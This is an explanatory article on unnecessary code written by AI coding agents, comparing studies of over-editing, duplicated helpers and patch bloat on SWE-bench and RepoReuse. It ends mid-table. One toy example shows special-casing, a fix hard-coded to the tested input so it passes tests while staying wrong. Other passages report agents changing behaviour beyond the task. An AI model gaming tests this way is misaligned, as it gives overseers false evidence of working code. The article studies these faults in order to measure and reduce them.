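# Unnecessary code from AI coding agents, and training them to prefer simplicity and reuse

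## Coding agents, test-based training and the kinds of unnecessary code

A coding agent is a language model that completes a programming task over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI are popular examples. The usual way to judge such an agent is to run automated tests on the code it produces, and model developers also use test results in training.

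Code can pass its tests and still include code the task didn't require. An agent may rewrite a whole function to fix a bug that needs one changed line, or write a helper function that the project already has. People then have to read and maintain the extra code. Researchers have started to measure it, and some have tried to train agents to write less of it with a simplicity reward, meaning any reward or penalty that favours smaller edits, shorter or simpler programs, or the reuse of existing code.

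### One bug, from report to patch

A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns some of that text into actions, by giving the model tools, instructions and limits. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?*, "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to what the model reads next, and the model writes another command. According to OpenAI, its Codex agent repeats this until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, though the main product is often the code changed along the way.

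For example, a user of Django, a Python framework for building websites, reported a bug that let usernames end in a line break. Django checked usernames against the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern for matching text. The square brackets permit letters, digits, the underscore and four other signs, and the `$` matches the end of the text. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted "anna" followed by a line break.

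An agent that receives this report and a copy of Django's code would typically search for the word "username", open the file with the pattern, run a few lines of Python to confirm that the bad name passes, change the pattern, and run the same lines again. Then it submits a patch, the set of line changes it has made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the developer patch for this bug, that is, the change that Django's human developers made. It makes the same replacement in two places:

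```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The minus sign marks a removed line and the plus sign marks an added one. `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text.

A test suite, which is a collection of small programs, then checks whether the patch works. Each test runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In this example, one would submit a name with a final line break and check that it is rejected. Regression tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, to guard against a fix that breaks ordinary usernames.

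The username bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test set drawn from 12 open-source Python repositories (a repository holds all of a project's code). The model is given the bug report and the old code but not the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It also found signs that every leading model it checked had been trained on some of the answers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the username fix from the task's identifier alone.

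Epoch AI, a research institute, reports its own runs of the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which is now labelled "Flawed". The page also describes a typical harness. The model gets a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches. It has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the later history of each repository so that the model cannot look up the human fix. The instructions cover the issue, the repository, the tools and the limit on how much text the model may use, and they forbid changes to the tests. They do not mention the size of the patch. The human fixes are short, averaging about 17 changed lines in a sample of these tasks examined by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

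### Four faults

The username check fits into a single function, which makes it easy to show what can go wrong.

```python
def valid_username(name):
    return re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None
```

The correct fix is to replace `$` with `\Z`. All the toy fixes below reject "anna" followed by a line break, as the bug report requires.

An agent can make the right change and then add code that nobody needs:

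```python
def valid_username(name):
    if name is None:
        return False
    if not isinstance(name, str):
        name = str(name)
    return re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z', name) is not None
```

If all the code that calls this function passes it text, the four new lines never change a result, but the next reader still has to wonder where a missing name might come from. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives a much larger example. A function had an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including code to validate input, convert number types and handle missing values. Both fixes passed the same five tests. The researchers gave the same input to 20 models, five times each, and the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60 across the models that passed every time.

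Over-editing means changing more existing code than the task requires:

```python
def valid_username(name):
    if not name:
        return False
    for char in name:
        if not (char.isalnum() or char in "_.@+-"):
            return False
    return True
```

This is correct because Python's `isalnum` and `\w` agree on what counts as a letter or a digit, but a reviewer has to know that or look it up, which the smaller fix doesn't require. Zhu and colleagues use "over-editing" for both needless additions and needless rewrites. That makes sense in a repair task, where any excess can be measured against a known smallest fix. Additions and rewrites are still worth distinguishing, because an agent that writes a new file can add a lot of useless code without changing any existing code.

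Rewrites can also introduce new mistakes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and -14.5 becomes -15. The faulty version mixed up "round up" and "round down", and swapping them on two lines fixes it. A model that the researchers had trained on correctness alone replaced the existing logic with its own, which still rounded -14.5 to -14.

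Rewriting what exists is a fault that shows only when one looks outside the patch:

```python
# text_utils.py, already in the repository
def matches_whole(pattern, text):
    return re.fullmatch(pattern, text) is not None

# users.py, new in the patch
def entire_match(pattern, text):
    found = re.match(pattern, text)
    return found is not None and found.end() == len(text)

def valid_username(name):
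    return entire_match(r'[\w.@+-]+', name)
```

The project now has two functions for one job, and a developer who later corrects one may not know about the other. Both work for usernames, but they don't always return the same result. For the pattern `a|ab` (either "a" or "ab") and the text "ab", the old function returns true and the new one returns false, because the new one uses `re.match`, which stops at the first alternative that fits.

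Special-casing is code that handles the tested inputs and not the general problem:

```python
def valid_username(name):
    if name == "anna\n":
        return False
    return re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None
```

Here `\n` is a line break. If "anna" with a line break is the only bad name in the tests, the code passes them but still gives an account to "bela" with a line break. SWE-bench Verified withholds its tests, but bug reports often include an example input and most repositories contain their own tests, so an agent may well have an example or test to fit its code to.

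A test checks a program's output. Code with needless checks, a rewritten function or a duplicate helper can give the right output for every input, so it can pass any test of its behaviour. A test may catch a mistake introduced by a needless rewrite, but it won't detect a needless rewrite that works correctly. Special-casing makes the code wrong, and a test with a fresh input exposes it. Adding more tests, or keeping tests out of the agent's reach, is therefore a sensible defence against special-casing, but it does nothing about the other faults, which require some measurement of the code itself.

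### How these models learn to write patches

A language model first learns to predict general text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Three more kinds of training shape how it writes code.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers, which makes those answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

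Any of these methods can train a model to prefer small edits. Zhu and colleagues tried all of them on repairing deliberately broken functions. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the smallest possible repairs as target answers. For DPO, they had the model write eight repairs per function, discarded those that failed the tests, and paired the smallest remaining edit with the largest. For reinforcement learning, they had the model write 16 repairs and scored each on its test results and edit size.

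Most reinforcement learning for coding agents bases the reward almost entirely on tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical small-scale example, with training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The agent issues commands inside a sealed environment, submits its work, and receives a reward of 1 if the test suite passes and 0 if it does not. On a larger scale, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the agent DeepSWE learned from verified task completion as its sole reward, and that the training of Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 environments in parallel. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that test results are also the main reward in the literature it surveys on fixing reported issues. Tests are appealing as a reward because they give consistent results and no one has to read the code.

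The method behind many of these results is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It remains a common point of comparison; *SPROUT* (2026), for example, measures its own method against standard GRPO on a coding model with 27 billion parameters. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on a task. GRPO does without it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average of the group serves as the expectation. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage as

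$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug, and two pass. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

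| Attempt | Lines in the patch | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | pass | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| B | 60 | pass | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| C | 5 | fail | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| D | 31 | fail | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |

The 2-line patch and the 60-line patch get the same reward because the formula doesn't include the number of lines. If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much the patches differ in length. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A pass/fail reward therefore cannot teach a model to write shorter solutions to tasks it already solves every time.

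The equal advantages in the table do not produce quite equal updates. In the version of GRPO that Ke and colleagues give, every token of an attempt gets the attempt's advantage, and the formula then averages over the attempt's length, so a long failure receives a weaker push per token than a short one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in the standard method that can favour longer responses. Length here covers everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so this is not a direct reward for longer patches.

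### Making size count

The obvious remedy is to include patch size in the reward. If attempt B loses 0.2 for its 60 lines, the rewards become 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.21 for A, +0.77 for B and −0.99 for each failure. Training would then favour the short patch over the long one, and both over failing.

Can a reward of this kind make models write simpler code without lowering task success? For single attempts at a problem, the usual measure of success is Pass@1, the share of attempts that pass all the tests. For agents in repositories, it is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the final patch passes all the task's tests. There are reasons to expect some harm. A line that no test requires can still be useful. For example, a check for missing input may matter to a user whose situation no test covers. A model under pressure to write little might also leave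 out part of a fix that needs 60 lines.

Most training experiments so far use small models that repair single functions, while most evidence of harm comes from large agents working in whole repositories. In the test set that Zhu and colleagues built, the average function has 10.4 executable lines, and half of the correct repairs change a single token. An agent in a repository has to find the right file, may create new ones, and could call thousands of existing functions. Training a model to leave the rest of a ten-line function alone gives it no practice in looking for a helper function in another folder.

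## How much of an agent's code is unnecessary

To find unnecessary code, researchers have compared an agent's patch with the one the developers wrote, broken a working function on purpose to see how much more a model changes than the repair requires, and run the tests without each piece of a finished patch. Their results seem to conflict. Some studies find that models write bloated patches, while the largest finds that agents leave slightly less unneeded code than developers do. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study removed before counting.

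### Patch length against the developer patch

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a call to design agents around the people who use them, compared the lengths of patches in characters:

$$\text{bloat ratio} = \frac{\text{length of the agent's patch}}{\text{length of the developer patch}}$$

They took patches from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all made with a harness called mini-swe-agent, and kept only those that resolved their tasks. Before counting, they deleted new files, non-Python files and test changes from both patches so that leftover scripts or documentation wouldn't count as bloat in the fix.

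Suppose an agent fixes the username bug from the previous section with a patch of five blocks, each a run of neighbouring changed lines. The developer's patch corrects two separate checks, one for unaccented English letters and one for letters of any script.

| Block | File | Change | Lines removed or added | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | validators.py | `$` becomes `\Z` in the English-letter check | 2 | 45 |
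| 2 | validators.py | `$` becomes `\Z` in the any-script check | 2 | 45 |
| 3 | validators.py | new method for missing names | 4 | 76 |
| 4 | test_validators.py | new tests | 10 | 400 |
| 5 | release notes (text file) | a sentence about the fix | 2 | 120 |

Block 3 adds this method to the any-script check:

```python
def __call__(self, value):
    if value is None:
        value = ''
    super().__call__(value)
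```

Django converts whatever it receives into text before checking it, so without this method a missing name becomes "None", which is a valid username. With the method, Django rejects the missing name. That may be an improvement, but it wasn't requested in the bug report.

The developer patch contains only blocks 1 and 2, which total 90 characters. Cleaning the agent's patch removes blocks 4 and 5 and leaves 166 characters, so the bloat ratio is 166 / 90, or about 1.84. Before cleaning, the agent's patch changes 20 lines, compared with 4 in the developer's.

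Wang and colleagues found average ratios consistently above 1. To check that a few very large patches weren't responsible, they also counted how often the ratio exceeded 1.5. It did so on more than 15% of resolved tasks for every model. Both figures tended to be higher for newer models. The average ratio had little relation to how many tasks a model resolved.

They then asked two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why the longer patches were longer. Each patch could have several causes. Both models cited wordy code, such as needless intermediate variables, in around 60% of cases, and changes beyond the task in 50% to 65%. They cited too many defensive checks in 20% to 30%, too much documentation in a similar share, and over-engineering in about 10%. I would be cautious about relying on these shares because the instructions required both models to assume that the developer patch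 was the minimal, optimal solution. The models also had to find at least one fault in each patch, so neither could answer that the extra code was useful.

The length ratio can also understate unnecessary code, because a patch that leaves out part of the fix is shorter. When Wang and colleagues had the same two models compare behaviour, both classified 57% of resolved patches as doing something different from the developer patch, and around 20% as lacking something the developer patch had.

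### Distance from the smallest repair

A developer's patch is not necessarily the shortest one that works, so a ratio of 1.2 may mean very little. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems with working solutions from the BigCodeBench test set and damaged each solution in one or two places, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, shifting the end of a range by one, or swapping `max` for `min`. They kept a damaged function only if it failed the problem's tests, so undoing the damage is a tiny repair that certainly works.

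Call the damaged function $C$, the function with the damage undone $G$, and the model's answer $M$. The distance $d$ between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Excess edit distance is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting before measuring distance, so comments that a model adds don't count against it. If a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token, correcting only that token gives a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that also adds 60 tokens of checks makes 61 changes and produces a function of 160 tokens, which gives a distance of 61/160, or 0.38. The excess is the difference between the two distances, 0.37.

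They also measured added cognitive complexity, which is the cognitive complexity of the model's answer minus that of the undamaged function. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. It rises with every branch and loop, and rises faster when these are nested.

Three developers, acquaintances of the researchers with five to ten years' experience, compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Cognitive complexity matched their choices less often, at 72.7% and 69.2%. A high excess usually means over-editing, but not always. One annotator examined 100 repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

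Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195 when the request did not mention preserving the code. The edit figures below cover only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.918 | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 0.912 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
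| GPT-5.5 | 0.808 | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.802 | 0.132 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.723 | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.713 | 0.438 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.4, which wrote 60 new lines in response to a one-line bug, has an average excess close to that of the 100-token example. Among the models selected here, those that repair the most functions tend to make the smallest edits, perhaps because every needless rewrite can break something. The correlation is loose, since GPT-5.5 has more than twice the excess of Mistral Medium but repairs almost the same share of functions.

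Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extra reasoning helped some models but not others. Bug difficulty doesn't explain the large edits. Errors in where a list slice begins or ends had the highest Pass@1 of the bug types that Zhu and colleagues singled out (0.874) and also the largest excess (0.353). They suspect that models treat a wrong boundary as a sign of missing checks or unsafe indexing.

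To see what the large edits contain, they made five damaged versions of each problem, 2,000 in all, and collected 10,000 repairs from five leading models. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than undoing the damage, and 530 had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted those 530 into categories, with more than one allowed per repair:

| Category | Share | What the model did |
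|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | solved the task afresh instead of patching it |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | changed outputs, side effects or how inputs get modified |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | added plots or reporting |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | added backup resources or hard-coded data |

In one case of contract drift, a function was supposed to write each processor measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug, but its code collected the measurements and wrote them as a single list. The tests passed, though a program that reads the file line by line would probably fail.

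GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, defensive generalization falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites rise to 69.7%, so the order of the two most common categories depends on which models' repairs are counted. When five models labelled the same sample, they agreed well on most categories but only moderately on contract drift.

This design measures unnecessary code precisely, but only for a narrow kind of task. The model can't search a repository or run the tests. The request also ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model might take "complete" as an invitation to add things. Asking it to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. The smallest fix for a realistic bug is also rarely known.

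According to Zhu and colleagues, the Precise Debugging Benchmark (Chai and colleagues, 2026) also injects bugs into correct programs, some of them from BigCodeBench, but it scores how precise a model's edits are separately from how many of the bugs the model fixes. Separate scores are useful when a program has several bugs, because they distinguish a model that fails by neatly fixing only one of them from a model that fails by rewriting everything to fix them all.

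### Removing each block

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures over-editing in real repositories without relying on a smallest fix. It covers 7,660 patches that 18 models produced with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. SWE-bench Verified accounts for 6,728 of them, and DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, accounts for the other 932. All the patches passed their tests.

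They split each patch into blocks, joining blocks with only one unchanged line between them and treating a new file as one block. Then they undid a single block, left the rest of the patch in place and ran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed, restored it and moved on to the next one.

$$\text{code necessity} = \frac{\text{code blocks whose removal makes a test fail}}{\text{all code blocks in the patch}}$$

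This fraction counts only code blocks, excluding tests, documentation, configuration files and blocks that change only comments or formatting. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so removing an agent's own tests would almost never change the result.

In the username patch, blocks 1, 2 and 3 are code. Suppose the task's tests try only the English-letter check. Removing block 1 makes a test fail, so it is needed. Removing either block 2 or block 3 changes no test result, even though without block 2 the any-script check would still accept a name with a final line break. The patch therefore has a code necessity of 1/3, and the developer patch, which consists of blocks 1 and 2, gets only 1/2.

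Goel and colleagues therefore graded the developer patches the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, mean code necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers, so about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unnecessary, compared with nearly 14% in an average developer patch. On DeepSWE, the means were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

The average gives each patch equal weight, and a patch with one code block automatically scores 1, because removing the block brings the bug back. More than half of the agents' patches have only one block. When all the blocks are pooled instead, 26% of the agents' blocks (3,987 of about 15,190) were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents and developers again have similar averages, at about 0.75 and 0.73.

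In the same patches, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers outside test files. For code blocks alone, the ratio was 0.86. Including test files raises the ratio to 2.33, but that compares patches with tests to patches without them, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately.

Goel and colleagues call an edit "extra" if the tests don't show that it is needed, which on SWE-bench includes all edits to tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features and a patch has about six times as many blocks, 58% of extra edits were code.

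It would be odd to call the agents' new tests bloat, because they catch many bugs and a reviewer may well want them. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code and ran several sets of tests against them. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, the older tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the task's own tests caught 77.1%.

The unneeded code is harder to dismiss as harmless, because it often changes how the program behaves. For most of the unneeded blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small scripts that called the changed code with various inputs, and Goel and colleagues ran the scripts with and without the block. Removing the block changed the behaviour in 89% of cases, for instance because the code raised an error in one version and suppressed it in the other.

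### Do agents leave more than developers?

The tests miss some blocks that the fix requires, such as block 2. To catch these, Goel and colleagues ran the scripts a third time, on the developers' version of the code. If that version behaved like the agent's full patch and not like the patch without the block, they reclassified the block as needed. Block 2 would pass this check, but block 3 would fail because the developers' version still accepts the missing name.

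Of the unneeded agent blocks they examined, 35.5% moved to the needed side. In another 44.6%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developers left alone. With the stricter check, the comparison between agents and developers changes sign:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Developers | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
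| makes a task test fail | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail or undoes behaviour shared with the developer patch | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 points |

The middle row is slightly biased against agents. A developer block is compared with the developer patch that contains it, so any change in behaviour makes it count as necessary. An agent's block must change behaviour in the same way the developers did, so if it handles an unusual input sensibly but differently, it still counts as unnecessary. The bottom row removes the developers' advantage but treats every unrequested change, including block 3, as necessary.

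I think the safest reading is that agents make unrequested changes to behaviour more often than developers do, but do not clearly write more dead code.

The standard set by developer patches also varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with large developer patches, only about half of the developers' code was needed to pass the tests. The two models that Goel and colleagues tried on it scored about 11 points higher than the developers.

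As a further check, Goel and colleagues looked at where the flagged blocks were. About 18% of the agents' code blocks lay outside every function that the developers had touched, compared with 43% of the blocks flagged as unneeded. A block's size was no better than chance at predicting whether it lay outside those functions. The flag seems to pick out code that a developer wouldn't have written, but the researchers have left the question of whether a reviewer would delete it for later study.

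### Differences between models

The models vary more than the averages suggest. These figures use the task tests alone:

| | SWE-bench Verified resolve rate | Code lines per developer line | Code necessity | DeepSWE code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | – | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.82 | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.85 | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 1.32 | 0.765 | 0.748 |
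| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 1.36 | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 0.922 | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.74 | 0.946 | 0.798 |

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all Gemini Flash models, left more. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

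Goel and colleagues then compared how models ranked by code necessity and by resolve rate. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reverse order to 1 for the same order, was −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified, which is indistinguishable from no correlation. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others on the same task. This suggests that it doesn't arise just because stronger models solve harder tasks, where patches might contain more code that the tests don't cover. The correlation is based on 17 models, and there are exceptions. Kimi K3 resolved 66.4% of the DeepSWE tasks with a code necessity of 0.822, well above the developers'. A model can therefore have a high success rate and write economical code, though the two don't usually go together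 on the longer tasks.

### What each study leaves out

The studies differ in what they delete, what they count and what they compare it with.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Goel and colleagues (code necessity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reported bugs in repositories | planted bugs in single functions | reported bugs and new features in repositories |
| Left out | new files, non-Python files, tests | comments, formatting | tests, documentation, configuration, comment-only blocks |
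| Counted | characters | tokens | blocks |
| Compared with | developer patch | undoing the planted bug | the same patch without the block |

Tests and documentation explain why Goel and colleagues can report both a ratio of 2.33 and very economical code. They don't explain why Wang and colleagues, who also removed tests and separate documentation files, still found agents' patches longer. Part of the difference comes from comments inside Python files, which Wang and colleagues kept. The treatment of new files has the opposite effect, because a needless new module adds nothing to Wang and colleagues' bloat ratio but counts as a code block for Goel and colleagues.

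The method of averaging may matter more. Suppose a developer changes 4 lines on one task and 100 on another, and an agent changes 12 and 80. The ratios of agent to developer lines are 3 and 0.8, which average 1.9. But the agent changed 92 lines in total and the developer changed 104, a ratio of 0.88. Wang and colleagues averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to tasks with a tiny developer patch. Goel and colleagues divided the totals. Their median ratio per task was 1.00, which is compatible with more than 15% of patches being over 1.5 times as long as the developer's.

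The models differ too, but the evidence is too mixed to say whether models in general are getting more or less verbose. Wang and colleagues found longer patches from newer models, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues the excess fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6, all without reasoning. It also fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The harness is a less likely cause, at least for code necessity. When Goel and colleagues compared the same models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and other harnesses, the average changed by less than 0.02.

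The contrast with Zhu and colleagues has a different source, which is that code necessity is judged one block of neighbouring lines at a time. In the previous section, one toy fix for the username bug corrected the pattern and added four lines of needless checks directly above it. Another replaced the pattern with a loop. Each fix is a single block, and removing it brings the bug back, so both have a perfect code necessity of 1. Excess edit distance would penalise both. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that blocks which mix needed and unneeded lines can mislead. Weighting blocks by their length doesn't help, because a mixed block still counts as needed in full. An agent could rewrite every function it touches and still score 1, provided that each rewrite contains part of the fix.

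## Writing again what already exists

Code necessity also misses duplicates. If an agent writes its own version of a function that the project already has, and the rest of the patch calls the new version, removing that version makes the tests fail, so the duplicate counts as needed. Detecting the duplicate requires knowing what existing code the agent could have called instead.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, solve this by building tasks around functions that already exist. Their test set, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five programming requests. Each chain is set in one of five established Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts.

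### How RepoReuse works

For each request, the agent adds a new file with about three functions. A new session of the same agent, with no memory of the previous one, then gets the next request and the project as the last session left it, including any mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests. For each one, it followed a map of which functions in the library call which others, picked a few related internal functions, and wrote a request that needs them but never names them. It also wrote a reference solution that calls them, which Ma and colleagues ran to get the expected test results, about 11 per request. From the second request on, the reference solution also builds on functions from earlier requests.

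The existing functions that the reference solution calls are the reuse targets. On average there are 1.9 from the original repository and 2.4 from the agent's own earlier work. For each kind, two fractions describe what the agent did:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets that the agent reads during this request}}{\text{all targets}}$$

$$\text{reuse rate} = \frac{\text{targets that the new code calls}}{\text{all targets}}$$

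An agent counts as having read a function if it has seen at least one line of the function's body, but not if it has only seen the file in a directory listing. Only direct calls count as reuse.

A target that the agent doesn't call isn't necessarily duplicated, since the new code may do without it. Ma and colleagues count a target as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls, leaving out Python's built-in ones. They apply this only to targets that call at least three such functions. A chain with at least one rewritten target is a duplicated chain, and it remains one for all later requests:

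$$C_{\text{dup}}(t) = \frac{\text{chains with a rewritten target by request } t}{\text{all chains}}$$

### One request worked by hand

Suppose a project contains `matches_whole`, the pattern-matching helper from the first section, and `read_rows`, which loads a spreadsheet. For two earlier requests, an agent has written `valid_username` and this function:

```python
def clean_record(row):
    row["name"] = fix_case(strip_spaces(row["name"]))
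    row["joined"] = parse_date(row["joined"])
    row["phone"] = format_phone(row["phone"])
    log_change(row)
    return row
```

The third request is for a function that loads a spreadsheet of users, tidies each record, and keeps those with a valid name and a five-digit postcode. The reference solution calls all four existing functions. The agent writes this:

```python
def import_users(path):
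    users = []
    for row in read_rows(path):
        row["name"] = fix_case(strip_spaces(row["name"]))
        row["joined"] = parse_date(row["joined"])
        row["phone"] = format_phone(row["phone"])
        if valid_username(row["name"]) and re.search(r'^\d{5}\Z', row["postcode"]):
            users.append(row)
    return users
```

| Target | Origin | Did the agent read it? | Does the new code call it? |
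|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rows` | repository | yes | yes |
| `matches_whole` | repository | no | no |
| `valid_username` | agent, first request | yes | yes |
| `clean_record` | agent, second request | yes | no |

For the repository functions, recall and reuse are both 1/2. For the agent's own functions, recall is 2/2 and reuse is 1/2. The agent never found `matches_whole`, so a better search might have helped. It read `clean_record` but didn't use it.

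The new code calls four of the five functions that `clean_record` calls. That is exactly 80%, so the target counts as rewritten and the chain as duplicated. The postcode check also repeats the work of `matches_whole`, but that helper makes only one call, so the rule does not apply to it. The duplicated-chain rate therefore misses copies of small helpers. It could also flag code that calls the same functions for a different purpose.

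### Never found, or read and not used

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and in OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. That makes eight combinations and 3,000 completed requests. These are the averages over the eight:

| | First request | Fifth request |
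|---|---|---|
| Repository targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Repository targets called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions called | 83.9% (second request) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely moved over the five requests, according to Ma and colleagues.

By the fifth request, the agents read far fewer repository functions but called almost as many. On the first request, they read 83.6% of the targets and called 64.5%, so they read at least 19% without calling them. On the fifth, they called at least 26% of the targets without reading them during that request. Ma and colleagues think the agents picked up these calls from files they had written earlier. If so, reading less barely reduced reuse, at least within five requests.

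When the agents didn't reuse their own functions, it was almost never because they hadn't found them. In every combination of model and harness, the agents read at least 98.9% of these targets but left between 13.6% and 33.0% uncalled. Some of this may be sensible. The agents passed all the tests on only 28% to 72% of requests, depending on the model and harness, so an earlier function could well be faulty, and an agent that notices this has a reason to avoid it. The instructions also forbade changes to existing files, so an agent that found a function that almost fit couldn't extend it, as a developer could, and had to use it as it was or write another.

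In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres the values in each category around their average. The next request was for summaries of centred values, and it listed that function. The agent read the function's whole source and then wrote the centring code again, in a solution of 262 lines. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines. Both solutions passed all ten tests. The existing function returns rows of plain values, and a caller has to pick out the right column, which may have made starting again look easier.

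The share of chains containing a duplicate can never fall, so its rise doesn't by itself show that the agent duplicates more often. If each request had the same 13.8% chance of producing a duplicate as the first, 52% of chains would contain one after five requests (1 − 0.862⁵), close to the observed 50.8%. This calculation assumes all chains are equally prone to duplication, so it could hide a small increase. But the figures fit a constant rate of duplication, with no duplicates removed, better than a rising one.

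The choice of model mattered more than the harness. These are the results in OpenCode, averaged over all requests except in the last column:

| Model | Repository targets called | Own functions called | Requests with all tests passed | Duplicated chains by the fifth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
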